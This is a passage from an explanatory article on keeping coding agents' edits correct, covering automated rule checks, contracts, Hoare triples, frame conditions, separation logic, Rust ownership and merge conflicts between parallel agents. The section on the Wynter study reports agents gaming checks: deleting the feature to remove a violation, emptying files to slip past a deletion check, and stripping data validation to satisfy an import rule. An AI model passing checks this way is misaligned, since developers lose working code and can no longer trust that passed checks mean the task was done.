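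A third group received comments from another language model instead of the checks, and only 50.3% of its results had no violations. Sharma's paper gives the same figures for this group under two different measures, which may be a copying error, so the 50.3% figure deserves less weight.

### Repairing a violation or deleting the feature

An agent can satisfy a check without doing what the developer wanted. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects and left five other changes correct. Three Claude models of different sizes worked on every change five times. In one arm, the agent reviewed the change without help and fixed any problems it found. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no code. Wynter counted a repair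 only if the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with checker | Feature removed alone | Removed with checker, no deletion check | Removed with checker and deletion check |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

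The last three columns show numbers of runs out of 125. The checker helped every model, and the medium model with the checker's findings did far better than the large model without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

Most of the gain came from rules that the agents could not see in the code. Working alone, all three models repaired nearly every defect visible in the code, such as leftover calls to a renamed function. For architectural rules, they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs alone and in 35 to 45 with findings. This fits the missing-fact explanation well, since the agents could usually make the repair once they knew which rule applied and where.

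The large model removed the feature in 35% of its runs alone. If the offending code is in a new file, deleting that file removes the violation. Scoring only whether the violation was gone would have given this model 80% instead of 45%.

CodeAssure's deletion check alerts the agent when a file that the change added is missing. With the check, agents mostly rewrote the code instead of deleting the file, but the average cost per change rose by between 13% and 42%. The improvement in repairs was statistically clear for the small and medium models but not for the large one. Agents also found ways around the check, such as emptying a file without deleting it. In two Python changes, some runs removed the code that validated data but kept the rest of the file, which satisfied the import rule but left the data unvalidated.

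On the five correct changes, agents working without the checker edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and the large model deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs. When the checker reported nothing, agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. However, agents without the checker were told to review a change and fix its problems, which may imply that there are some, while agents with the checker were told to fix reported findings, and there were none. The difference may come from the wording of the instructions as much as from the checker.

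An agent that relies on a checker may miss errors the checker doesn't report. One change added a required input to a shared function and left four calls to it out of date, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, the small model fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the checker. The larger models avoided this problem by giving the new input a default value.

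Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure. The checker had each project's rules in advance, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Nine free tools with their standard settings found only 8 of the 31 defects, mainly because they lacked the projects' rules. The results therefore show the value of having rules in a form that a program can check, which somebody has to write first.

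### What a check can decide

An automatic check can completely decide a rule that depends only on the text of the code. For example, it can scan every import statement in one folder to determine whether any refers to another folder, or find every direct call to a forbidden function. The check doesn't need information about the rest of the program, and its result doesn't depend on the inputs the program later receives.

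Even checks on these rules can miss dependencies. A program can load a module while it runs, using a name it has just computed, and no import statement will show the dependency. Ghimire and Damian's checker counted only ordinary import statements, and when they examined 40 rules it had passed, they found that it had missed violations of 5. A project can narrow this gap by also forbidding the constructs that hide dependencies. Loosely worded rules are a bigger obstacle. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences about dependencies but could turn only 176 into checks. The rest often failed because they named a part of the system that didn't correspond to any folder.

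Automatic checks can only approximate other rules. A check can confirm that a new command comes with a test file, but that file may test nothing useful. It can confirm that a feature's files still exist, but the feature may no longer work. Whether one component improperly uses another's stored data depends on what the data is for, so ContextCov uses a language model to judge this and treats the result as a warning.

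The ledger's rule shows how quickly an exact check becomes an approximate one. A search for `balances.remove` outside Ledger.java would catch the agent's original edit, but it would miss this version:

```java
Map<String, Integer> accounts = ledger.balances;
accounts.remove(name);
```

The second line changes the same table under another name. A stricter check could reject any mention of `balances` outside the file, but it would also reject a report that only reads the balances. Java has this stricter check built in. If the programmer declares `balances` private, the compiler rejects any code outside the class that refers to it directly, and reports must call the ledger's functions to get the figures they need. This works as long as none of those functions passes the table itself to outside code.

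The private declaration reduces the code that could break the invariant from the whole program to one class. An agent that adds `close` to that class will have `deposit` nearby. But if it removes the account without updating the total, the code still compiles and breaks no structural rule, because the rule only restricts where the change is made, while the invariant depends on the resulting numbers.

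## Contracts between a procedure and its callers

Ruling out a `close` function that leaves the total wrong requires stating what each procedure (a callable block of code, such as `deposit`) does to the ledger's figures. A contract states this as a precondition, which the caller must ensure before running the procedure, and a postcondition, which the procedure then guarantees.

### A contract for deposits

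Here is a contract for `deposit`, written as comments above the original code:

```java
// requires amount > 0
// requires total == sum(balances)
// ensures  balances[name] == old(balances[name]) + amount
// ensures  total == sum(balances)
void deposit(String name, int amount) {
    balances.merge(name, amount, Integer::sum);
    total += amount;
}
```

In this notation, `old(...)` is a value from before the call, `sum(balances)` adds up all the balances, and an account that doesn't exist counts as holding 0.

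Logicians write the claim that code meets its contract as a Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare, who introduced the idea in 1969:

{P} C {Q}

In a triple, P is the precondition, C is the code and Q is the postcondition. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a triple as valid if every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P finishes in a state satisfying Q. Some textbooks leave termination out of the definition and prove it separately.

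A verifier, which is a program that checks such claims mathematically, can work backwards from the postcondition. For an assignment `x = e`, the rule is that Q holds afterwards exactly when Q, with *e* written in place of *x*, held before. Take the guarantee that `total` equals `sum(balances)`:

1. The last line adds `amount` to `total`. For the guarantee to hold after that line, `total + amount` must equal `sum(balances)` before it.
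2. The line above adds `amount` to one balance, and therefore to the sum. Before that line, `total + amount` must equal `sum(balances) + amount`.
3. Subtracting `amount` from both sides leaves `total == sum(balances)`, which the precondition supplies.

This covers every deposit without using the condition `amount > 0`, which is a business rule that the arithmetic doesn't need. But it treats `amount` as a whole number of any size, while Java's `int` wraps round to a negative number beyond 2,147,483,647. A verifier that models Java exactly would reject this contract until someone added a limit on the size of a deposit. The examples below leave that limit out.

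### The call rule

Suppose an agent now adds a procedure that pays 2% interest:

```java
// requires balances[name] >= 0
// requires total == sum(balances)
// ensures  total == sum(balances)
void payInterest(String name) {
    int interest = balances.getOrDefault(name, 0) * 2 / 100;
    deposit(name, interest);
}
```

Modular verification checks each procedure without examining the bodies of the procedures it calls. At a call to `deposit`, the verifier must prove the precondition of `deposit` for the actual arguments. It may then assume only the postcondition about the state after the call.

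When `payInterest` calls `deposit`, the total matches the balances, because `payInterest` requires that and calculating the interest changes neither. But the verifier cannot prove that `interest` is above 0. An account holding 30 earns 60 / 100, which is 0 in Java's whole-number division, so the verifier rejects the call, although a test on the account holding 50 would have passed. The agent can skip the deposit when the interest is 0, or relax the precondition of `deposit` to `amount >= 0`. The check succeeds with either repair, because the postcondition of `deposit` is what `payInterest` has to guarantee.

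A caller can rely only on what the postcondition states. This postcondition doesn't cover other accounts, so contracts also need a clause stating what a procedure doesn't change.

### What an agent has to read

To make a verified edit, an agent needs the procedure's body and contract, the contracts of the procedures it calls, and the definitions of terms such as `sum`. The amount of text grows with the number of procedures the code calls, not with the size of the program. For `payInterest` it is about a dozen lines, and would be even if the ledger belonged to a program as large as Linux.

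Lin and colleagues built a system on this principle. They gave each function in a C program its own agent, which could change that function's contract but only read the contracts of the functions it called. If a called function had no contract yet, the agent guessed one from the function's body. The verifier Frama-C checked the results. On a parser for security certificates, with 210 functions and 20,423 lines, agents running Claude Opus 4.5 proved all the checks for run-time errors, such as invalid memory access, in under six hours. The better of two earlier tools proved 58% of them in about 70 hours.

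However, the agents proved only 91% of the contract clauses and related claims they wrote. A proof about one function can depend on a precondition that nobody has proved holds when the function is called, so the result falls slightly short of a guarantee. It also concerns crashes, and doesn't show that the parser reads certificates correctly.

Contracts can even expose an error in a procedure whose own contract is inadequate. Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty `close` gave it a contract guaranteeing only that the account is gone. The body meets that contract, so the verifier accepts it. But for any procedure that calls `close` and then `deposit`, the verifier must prove that the total matches the balances when `deposit` is called. It can't prove this from the contract of `close`, so it rejects the caller without running the program. The error stays hidden if no verified code needs the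 invariant after closing an account.

### Changes that leave callers undisturbed

The call rule also determines which later edits are safe. The proof of every caller of `deposit` used the facts that the precondition P held at the call and the postcondition Q held afterwards. If an agent rewrites the body and it still satisfies {P} C {Q}, every caller's proof remains valid and nobody needs to reread the callers.

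Suppose the agent changes a procedure's contract from precondition P and postcondition Q to P′ and Q′. Existing callers have proved P, so their calls are still permitted if P implies P′. They have relied on Q, so their conclusions still follow if Q′ implies Q whenever the call satisfied P. The contract can therefore require less of its callers, or guarantee more to them, without any existing caller being checked again. Any other change requires checking them all.

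| Change to `deposit` | Check its body again? | Check its callers again? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculate the total from all the balances | Yes | No |
| Accept a deposit of 0 | Yes | No |
| Also guarantee that the account exists afterwards | Yes | No |
| Require deposits to be at most 10,000 | No | Yes |
| Stop guaranteeing that the total matches the balances | No | Yes |

In the last two rows, an unchanged body needs no new check because the old proof already covers a less demanding contract.

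The work can spread beyond direct callers. If `payInterest` can't show that the interest is at most 10,000, its author may have to add a limit to its precondition, and then its callers need checking too. Lin and colleagues measured how much time this takes on a 53-function part of the parser in which calls run ten deep. With 32 agents working at once, the first pass took a nineteenth of the time a single agent needed for the whole job. Repairing mismatched contracts afterwards reduced the overall speedup to a factor of seven.

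Some of those repairs are requests that agents make while working on a caller. An agent working on `payInterest`, for example, might ask for `deposit` to accept 0. When Lin and colleagues stopped agents from making such requests, the share of contract claims proved fell from 99.7% to 81% on the parts of the parser with the deepest calls.

### Merging the work of parallel agents

The same reasoning shows when two agents can edit a program at once. Suppose one agent rewrites the body of `deposit` while another rewrites the body of `payInterest`, each in its own copy of the project, and neither changes a contract. The proof of the new `payInterest` used the contract of `deposit`, not its body, so it still holds with the new body of `deposit`. The proof of the new `deposit` didn't involve `payInterest`. After the merge, every procedure still has a valid proof. This works for any number of agents,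 provided the merge keeps each body intact and the contracts record what each procedure leaves unchanged.

Contract changes need more care because an agent that tightens the precondition of `deposit` can check every caller in its own copy of the code, but not a call that another agent is adding at the same time. The verifier has to check that call after the merge.

Without contracts, two edits that are each correct alone can produce a faulty program when merged. For example, an earlier version of the ledger might have stored no total and added up the balances whenever someone asked. One agent makes it faster by storing a `total` that `deposit` updates. Another agent, starting from the same old version, adds a `close` function that removes an account. The first edit works alone because nothing removes accounts. The second works alone because the program still adds up the remaining balances,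 50 and 30, and reports 80. The merged program reports 100 because `close` doesn't subtract the removed account's balance from `total`.

The edits change different lines, so the merging software reports no conflict. Longer contexts and better search would not have helped the agent that wrote `close`, because the rule it broke did not yet exist in its copy of the code.

Contracts make this clash detectable, though they don't prevent it. The agent that introduces the stored total must add `total == sum(balances)` to the contract of `deposit`. If `close` lacks the same guarantee, the check fails at the next caller that needs it. If someone adds the guarantee, the check fails on the body of `close`.

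### Semantic merge conflicts in practice

Programmers call such a clash a semantic merge conflict, which *RefFilter* (2025) defines as independently correct changes that cause unintended behaviour once combined. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes it from textual conflicts, which halt the merge, and build conflicts, which stop the merged code from compiling.

The problem is older than coding agents. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri, 2018) describes two programmers who fix the same bug by adding 1 to a variable in different places, so the merged program adds 2. The paper proposes a check that needs no contracts. If either edit changes a result, the merged program must give the changed result, and if neither does, the result must stay the same. Its tool proved this for 75% of 52 merges from real projects and found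 eleven real violations.

It is unclear how often parallel agents cause these conflicts. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example much like the ledger's, in which one agent adds a cache of prices and another adds a bulk update that bypasses it. They also constructed 36 tasks around real helper functions in Django. In each task, a scripted edit changed a helper while an agent, unaware of the edit, wrote code that used the helper. The edit and the agent's code failed together in 105 of 108 runs.

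Only 1 of 834 runs showed interference on pairs of tasks drawn from changes that Django's developers had already accepted. Development and review had probably made those changes compatible, whereas the constructed tasks contained a conflict by design. Neither figure estimates how often interference occurs in unreviewed parallel work.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested coding agents on pairs of requests that do interact. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 62% of cases where they called for conflicting edits to the same code, and in 86% of cases where the two pieces of code had to share an interface. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, satisfied both in 16% and 57% of cases, respectively. Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of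 the loss. They usually discussed the right subjects, but some read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

A written specification seems to help more than a conversation. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different methods of the same class, telling one to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. The share of tests passed fell from 58% with full documentation to 25% with only the methods' names and parameters. When another agent merged the code written from names and parameters alone, the share rose to 89% if that agent had the full documentation, about the same as when one agent wrote the whole class. Adding a report of the conflicts did not improve the result. The opposing instructions exaggerate the problem, and a merging agent with full documentation may rewrite the class instead of reconciling the two halves.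 Still, the documentation helped that agent more than the conflict report did.

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves part of this job into the harness. Agents record what their modules will offer, and the harness rejects finished code that doesn't match the record. If an agent revises a record, the harness stops agents that depend on that record from finishing until they have read the new version, much as the rule for contract changes requires. In one set of runs, the harness found at least one mismatch in 54% of tasks.

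Teams using the system scored 28% higher on tests, in relative terms, than teams that exchanged ordinary messages, though shared notes about the code may account for some of the gain. The checks cover names, parameters and the form of the data, but not behaviour, so they would accept a `close` function that leaves the total wrong.

A team of agents can write a large program with tests alone to guide them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took two weeks in early 2026 to write a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, worked in its own copy of the code, and merged the others' changes before submitting its own.

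Near the end, though, new features frequently broke existing ones, so Carlini enforced stricter automatic tests on each change. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the files and left a random remainder to the new compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together.

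Carlini doesn't report how many breakages came from merging and how many a single agent would have caused anyway. The project also had an unusual advantage, because GCC could supply correct results for comparison. A company's ledger has no such reference program, so agents working on it depend more on written contracts and tests.

### Proof and checks at run time

A team that cannot prove its contracts can still have the program check them as it runs. The program evaluates the precondition when a call begins and the postcondition when it ends, and stops if either is false. If `close` removed an account holding 20, the program would stop inside `close` instead of printing a wrong average later. A false precondition usually means an error in the caller, and a false postcondition usually means an error in the procedure.

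Like a test, a run-time check covers only the runs that happen. It also slows the program, and adding up a million balances after every deposit would defeat the purpose of storing the total. A proof adds no running time, but it takes more effort to write. A verifier can also fail to verify correct code because it runs out of time or needs an intermediate step that nobody has supplied.

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, had models write contracts as Python assertions, which stop a program when their conditions are false. They gave the same contracts to a random test generator and to CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that violate a contract by analyzing the code symbolically. With contracts from GPT-5, CrossHair found 14 of 31 bugs in solutions to introductory programming exercises, and the random tester found 8. Even with contracts written by people, CrossHair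 could confirm only 19 of the 31, so the quality of the models' contracts explains only part of the shortfall.

### How well models write contracts

In their main experiment, Richter and Wehrheim gave models a written description of each of 164 small Python functions but not the code. They counted a contract as sound if CrossHair found no conflict with a correct implementation within a minute, which is strong evidence but not proof. GPT-5's contracts were sound 81.1% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 13.0% when the researchers asked for postconditions alone.

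Most of the difference came from inputs that the functions were never meant to handle. For example, a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number has no sensible answer for 1, so without a precondition that excludes 1, the verifier reports a bug in correct code. A sound contract can still be too weak to be useful. Only 29.9% of GPT-5's sound contracts let CrossHair detect every faulty version of the function that the researchers tried.

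Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, obtained much lower rates on solutions to programming-contest problems in C. Each model had one attempt, with its extended reasoning switched off, and Frama-C had to prove every part of the result. For 500 correct programs, the results for GPT-5.5 depended heavily on what it could read:

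| Material given to GPT-5.5 | Specifications verified |
| --- | ---: |
| The code | 36.6% |
| The written requirement and the code | 25.2% |
| The written requirement and the function's signature | 10.4% |

A signature gives only a function's name, inputs and result type. Without the code, the model could not supply the facts about loops that the verifier needs. Even given the code alone, GPT-5.5 did much worse on loops, succeeding on 80% of programs with branches but no loops and 14% of programs with nested loops.

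Supplying the requirement along with the code lowered the verification rate. In one problem, the code calculated the size of a pattern with a single formula. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. The requirement instead defined each pattern in terms of the previous one. A postcondition that followed this definition needed a proof by induction, which the verifier couldn't find. So a higher verification rate partly reflects contracts that repeat the code.

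Copying is harmful when the code is wrong. Wang and colleagues also gave the models 903 incorrect programs with their requirements, without mentioning the errors. For about a quarter of these programs, the models wrote a contract that the researchers' tests classified as faithful to the requirement. With GPT-5.5, 33 incorrect programs passed verification, 27 because the contract repeated the program's mistake and 6 because the contract was too weak to exclude it. The tests could not classify another 303 of GPT-5.5's contracts, so the share of faithful ones may be higher.

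*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results, on 110 programs averaging about 23 lines in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ran in parallel and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 47% of the programs at the first attempt and on 98.2% within eight. In a manual comparison, 96.4% of the contracts were logically equivalent to those experts had written.

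Repeated attempts clearly matter, but the programs and languages differ too much to attribute the whole gap between the studies' results to feedback. Faria and colleagues also guarded well against empty contracts. Each program came with tests, and the verifier had to prove the expected results from the contract alone, without using the procedure's body. A contract for `close` that guaranteed only the account's removal would fail a test that expected the total to fall from 100 to 80. An agent writing a new procedure should therefore base its contract on the request, and an overseer can supply tests like these to check the contract before anyone relies on it.

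### Behaviour that no contract states

Programmers may object that an agent could keep every contract and still break the program, because callers come to depend on what a procedure actually does, including behaviour its contract doesn't promise. According to Hyrum's law, with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system.

The Dafny study includes a search procedure whose contract requires it to return a position at which a value occurs in a list. The code happens to return the earliest one. In the list 3, 2, 1, 3, a search for 3 returns position 0, although position 3 would also be correct. If an agent rewrites the search to start from the end, the new body still meets the contract, but a caller that needs the earliest match now gets the wrong position.

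If the verifier has checked the caller, this can't happen unnoticed. After the call, the verifier assumes only that the value occurs at the returned position, so a caller whose contract depends on the earliest match would have failed its check when someone wrote it, before the search changed.

The objection is stronger outside verified code. Most programs have callers that no verifier has examined, and a run-time check on the search would find nothing wrong, because the search still meets its contract. Contracts like these also don't cover speed. A version of `deposit` that recalculates the total each time meets its contract, but could make a payroll run over a million accounts far too slow. These cases still require testing the callers and measuring the running program.

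If a caller turns out to depend on getting the earliest match, adding that guarantee to the contract does not affect other callers, but every later version of the body must satisfy it. In one attempt at this program, the models added the guarantee unprompted, apparently because the code returned the earliest match, though the description allowed any match. Faria and colleagues caught this when the verifier proved a test that it should have been unable to prove. If the guarantee had stayed, an agent writing a faster search later would have had to keep returning the earliest match or recheck every caller before removing the guarantee.

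## Stating what a procedure leaves unchanged

The contract for `deposit` guarantees that the named balance rises by the right amount and that the total matches the balances, but not that the other accounts stay unchanged. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal hold 50, 30 and 20. A version of `deposit` that pays 10 into Ana's account, takes 5 from Ben's and sets the total to 105 meets the contract.

No sensible programmer would write that version, but the verifier has to allow for it, because it checks a caller using only the contract. For example, a procedure might confirm that Ben has 30, pay 10 into Ana's account and then withdraw 30 from Ben's. After the deposit, the verifier can't prove that Ben still has 30, so it rejects correct code. It must also discard every fact it had established about invoices, addresses and stock levels, because the contract doesn't mention those either.

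A frame condition closes this gap. It states what a procedure may change, and hence what the procedure leaves unchanged.

### The frame problem

In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the same difficulty while describing actions in logic. To prove that one person could reach another by telephone, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, they might need *mn* such assumptions. They called this the frame problem. As one solution, they suggested listing what each action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same.

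Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993) connected the problem to procedure specifications in *"And nothing else"*. They found that specifications became long, cumbersome and hard to change because there was no way to write "and nothing else changes". A program with 200 procedures and 1,000 stored values could need nearly 200,000 statements that a particular procedure leaves a particular value unchanged, and each new value could require up to 200 more. An agent that sees only part of the program couldn't write such a list, because to state that `deposit` leaves invoices unchanged, it would have to know that the program has invoices.

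Borgida and colleagues instead proposed explanation closure axioms, which are rules organised by data. For the ledger, one such rule might be "if Ben's balance changed, someone ran `deposit` or `close` on Ben's account". They also outlined an algorithm that generates these rules from contracts written in a restricted language. The rules are short, but each depends on the full list of procedures that can change a value, so a new procedure can make an old rule false. The methods below attach the frame condition to the procedure.

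### Modifies clauses and dynamic frames

A `modifies` clause lists the memory that a procedure may change. With one, the contract for `deposit` becomes:

```java
// requires amount > 0
// requires total == sum(balances)
// modifies balances, total
// ensures  balances[name] == old(balances[name]) + amount
// ensures  for every other name n, balances[n] == old(balances[n])
// ensures  total == sum(balances)
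```

The verifier uses the clause twice. When it checks the body of `deposit`, it rejects any change to existing memory outside the list. When it checks a caller, it discards any facts it had established about `balances` and `total` before the call, keeps everything else, and adds the postcondition. Facts about invoices therefore still hold after the call, even though the specification of `deposit` doesn't mention invoices.

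The second `ensures` line is still necessary because the list includes the whole table of balances, which permits a change to Ben's. The *Specifications* chapter of Dafny's manual describes clauses that can list an object or one of its fields, but there is no short form for one element of an array. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, lets a specification list a single array element or a range. It computes the element's position from the values before the call, so a caller can tell in advance what the call might change.

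Dafny also requires a `reads` clause on functions that depend on changeable memory. Suppose a function adds up unpaid invoices and its `reads` clause lists only the invoices. A deposit changes none of them, so the verifier can prove that the function still gives the same answer without examining the function's body. According to the manual, the two kinds of clause are part of what lets Dafny check one method at a time.

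But a fixed list exposes the ledger's internal fields to every caller, and it goes out of date when the ledger starts to store data in further objects. Dynamic frames solve this with ghost state, which is data that exists only for the proof. In Dafny, this is usually a ghost field named `Repr` that holds the set of objects that make up the ledger, and the contract includes `modifies Repr`. If an agent later gives the ledger its own log of payments, it adds the log to `Repr`, and the `modifies` clause stays the same.

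Callers have to know that the sets don't overlap. If a program has two ledgers, a deposit in one leaves the other unchanged only if no object belongs to both. Constructors therefore guarantee that a new ledger consists of new objects, and each procedure that adds objects needs a similar guarantee. Writing these guarantees takes a lot of repetitive text, but *Software Specification*, course notes from the University of Lisbon, describes a Dafny option that inserts much of it automatically.

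Meyer's *Framing the frame problem (new paper)* argues that people shouldn't write frame conditions. His method infers them from postconditions and then computes what the code actually changes. That would suit agents well, since a forgotten postcondition would show up as an unexpected change. A reader replied that some of what needs stating involves objects and classes that the contract's author has no vocabulary to describe. An agent that has read only part of the program has even less of that vocabulary.

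### Separation logic and the frame rule

Someone writing modifies clauses must state which objects are distinct, whereas separation logic builds that statement into its notation. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) explains how O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed the logic for programs whose variables can refer to the same memory.

The logic describes the heap, the memory where a program keeps objects that several variables can refer to. The formula `a ↦ 50` means the cell at address `a` holds 50. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q, read "P and separately Q", holds when the heap splits into two parts that share no cell, with P true of one and Q of the other. So `a ↦ 50 ∗ b ↦ 50` implies that `a` and `b` are different cells. With an ordinary "and", they could be two names for the same cell, which programmers call aliasing.

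The frame rule lets a verifier extend a proof about a few cells to a larger memory. In the form that Cao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Proof Pearl*, give, with R as the frame:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The side condition is that C must not assign to any variable that R mentions.

To apply the rule to the ledger, suppose cells `a`, `b` and `c` hold Ana's, Ben's and Cal's balances, and `t` holds the total. A deposit of 10 for Ana executes two lines of code.

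| Line | What the line changes | Frame R | Heap afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | | `a ↦ 50 ∗ b ↦ 30 ∗ c ↦ 20 ∗ t ↦ 100` |
| Add 10 to `a` | `a ↦ 50` to `a ↦ 60` | `b ↦ 30 ∗ c ↦ 20 ∗ t ↦ 100` | `a ↦ 60 ∗ b ↦ 30 ∗ c ↦ 20 ∗ t ↦ 100` |
| Add 10 to `t` | `t ↦ 100` to `t ↦ 110` | `a ↦ 60 ∗ b ↦ 30 ∗ c ↦ 20` | `a ↦ 60 ∗ b ↦ 30 ∗ c ↦ 20 ∗ t ↦ 110` |

Each line needs a proof about one cell, and the frame carries the rest across. The same reasoning gives a contract for the whole procedure:

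{`a ↦ x ∗ t ↦ y`} deposit *n* {`a ↦ x + n ∗ t ↦ y + n`}

Although this contract mentions only two cells, it guarantees that the call leaves Ben, Cal and every invoice unchanged. A caller can also use it to show that the ledger's invariant still holds. If the total *y* equalled *x* plus the other balances before the call, then *y* + *n* equals *x* + *n* plus the same other balances afterwards.

The rule works because a triple in separation logic, unlike an ordinary Hoare triple, also guarantees that the code touches only the cells its precondition describes, plus any it creates. The version of `deposit` that takes 5 from Ben cannot be proved correct with this precondition, because the precondition gives it no access to `b`.

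The side condition deals with variables. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) describes a program's state as a store, which holds the variables, and a heap. The separating conjunction divides only the heap. Suppose the frame is `b ↦ m`, where the variable `m` is 30. If the code sets `m` to 0, Ben's cell still holds 30, but the formula `b ↦ m` is now false. The frames in the table above mention only fixed numbers and addresses that neither line reassigns.

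O'Hearn also extended the logic to parallel code, where each thread works on its own part of the heap. If one thread makes a deposit for Ana and another makes one for Ben, they use different balance cells but the same total, `t`, so they need a lock that lets only one thread use `t` at a time. A verified version of the xv6 operating-system kernel, discussed later, uses this concurrent form of the logic.

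The main drawback of separation logic is the length of its proofs. O'Hearn reports 2,832 lines of proof for 134 lines of cryptographic code, and 216,000 lines for about 1,300 lines of a commercial operating-system kernel. Those proofs established strong properties, and people wrote them before coding agents existed. Proofs are simplest for data that divides cleanly, such as lists and trees, and much more elaborate for structures whose parts point to one another in many ways.

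### Ownership in Rust

Rust programmers get a weaker frame condition from the compiler, with no proof to write. Every value has one owner, and a function's signature shows how it borrows values that belong to others:

```rust
fn average(ledger: &Ledger) -> i64
fn deposit(ledger: &mut Ledger, name: &str, amount: i64)
fn add(balance: &mut i64, amount: i64)
```

An `&` reference normally allows only reading, and an `&mut` reference also allows changes. While code is using an `&mut` reference, the compiler rejects any other access to the same value. A call to `deposit` can therefore change anything in the ledger it receives, but not a second ledger that the caller owns. A call to `add` can change one balance. Programmers write these symbols anyway, so the frame condition needs no further annotation.

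Rust's rule closely resembles separation logic. According to O'Hearn, researchers used Iris, a modern separation logic, to provide a foundation for Rust's type system, because the transfer of ownership is central to both. But the compiler checks only which code may change a value, not what the new value is. The `deposit` that takes 5 from Ben compiles, because Ben's balance is part of the ledger that the function may change. Programmers can also get around the rule in several ways, including global variables, types such as `RefCell` that allow changes through an `&` reference, and code marked `unsafe`. The rule also constrains a program's design, because programmers have to arrange data so that each value has a clear owner.

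### Aliases, caches and callbacks

Aliasing can break the ledger's invariant in a procedure that looks correct:

```java
void transfer(String from, String to, int amount) {
    int a = balances.get(from);
    int b = balances.get(to);
    balances.put(from, a - amount);
    balances.put(to, b + amount);
}
```

A transfer shouldn't change the total. But if someone transfers 10 from Ana to Ana, the third line stores 40 and the fourth replaces it with 60, so the total rises by 10.

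A `modifies` clause doesn't prevent this, since the procedure may change the table. The verifier finds the error only if the contract requires the total to match the balances. The proof then fails when `from` and `to` are equal. In separation logic, the natural precondition, `from ↦ x ∗ to ↦ y`, excludes that case, so each caller has to show that the accounts are different. In Rust, the compiler rejects a call that passes the same variable as two `&mut` balances. But it would accept a Rust version of the code above, because it doesn't compare names used to look up entries in a table.

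Caching is also awkward, because it changes memory even though the caller sees no difference. Suppose `average` stores its last result to avoid repeating the calculation. A Dafny function can't update existing memory, even when the programmer supplies a faster implementation for it, so the cached version must be a method that lists the cache in its `modifies` clause. Callers must then allow for that change in their own `modifies` clauses.

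In basic separation logic, two components that share the cache can't both own it. O'Hearn describes later work on "fictional separation", which lets callers treat data as separate even though the implementation shares it. Proving the implementation correct then takes more work. Rust programmers can put the cache in a `RefCell` so that `average` can update it through `&Ledger`, but the signature no longer shows that the call leaves the ledger's memory unchanged.

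The cached average also goes stale, because a deposit changes the balances but leaves the cache untouched, as the frame condition requires. In Dafny, the predicate "the cached average matches the balances" must include the balances in its `reads` clause. Since `deposit` changes them, the verifier no longer assumes that the predicate holds after the call. Making `deposit` restore the match requires an invariant that spans both objects, which the next section covers.

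A callback is code that one part of a program supplies for another part to run. For example, `deposit` might run a function that notifies the customer. The author of `deposit` can't know what every such function will change. Dafny requires the shared interface to declare a `modifies` set, and each implementation may change only what is in that set. A small set rules out useful callbacks, such as one that writes to a log elsewhere, but with a large set, callers of `deposit` can be sure of very little that stays unchanged.

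Separation logic handles callbacks by making the callback's contract part of the contract for `deposit`, which adds to the proof. If `deposit` keeps ownership of the ledger while the callback runs, the callback can't touch a ledger whose total is out of date. Rust's compiler rejects a callback that holds its own `&mut` reference to the ledger during a deposit. Programmers often use `RefCell` instead, which moves the check to run time. The program then stops if the callback tries to change a ledger that `deposit` is already changing.

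### What an agent can leave unread

A programmer who has worked on the ledger for years knows that deposits don't affect invoices, but an agent that has just opened the project has to find this out. If the contract for `deposit` includes frame conditions, the agent can learn it from a line or two. Otherwise it has to read the body of `deposit`, then the bodies of the procedures that `deposit` calls, and so on.

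A longer context or better search gives an agent more of the facts an edit requires, while a frame condition reduces the number of facts required. An agent adding a call to `deposit` can ignore any effects the contract rules out, including effects on code it doesn't know about.

Industrial practice supports this. Facebook deployed Infer, a tool that uses the frame rule to analyse each proposed change without analysing the whole program. Facebook's programmers changed a codebase of millions of lines thousands of times a day, and O'Hearn considers the ability to analyse changes separately even more important than the ability to handle large programs. Infer works out preconditions and frames itself, but it checks properties such as memory safety, which are weaker than those a full contract would express.

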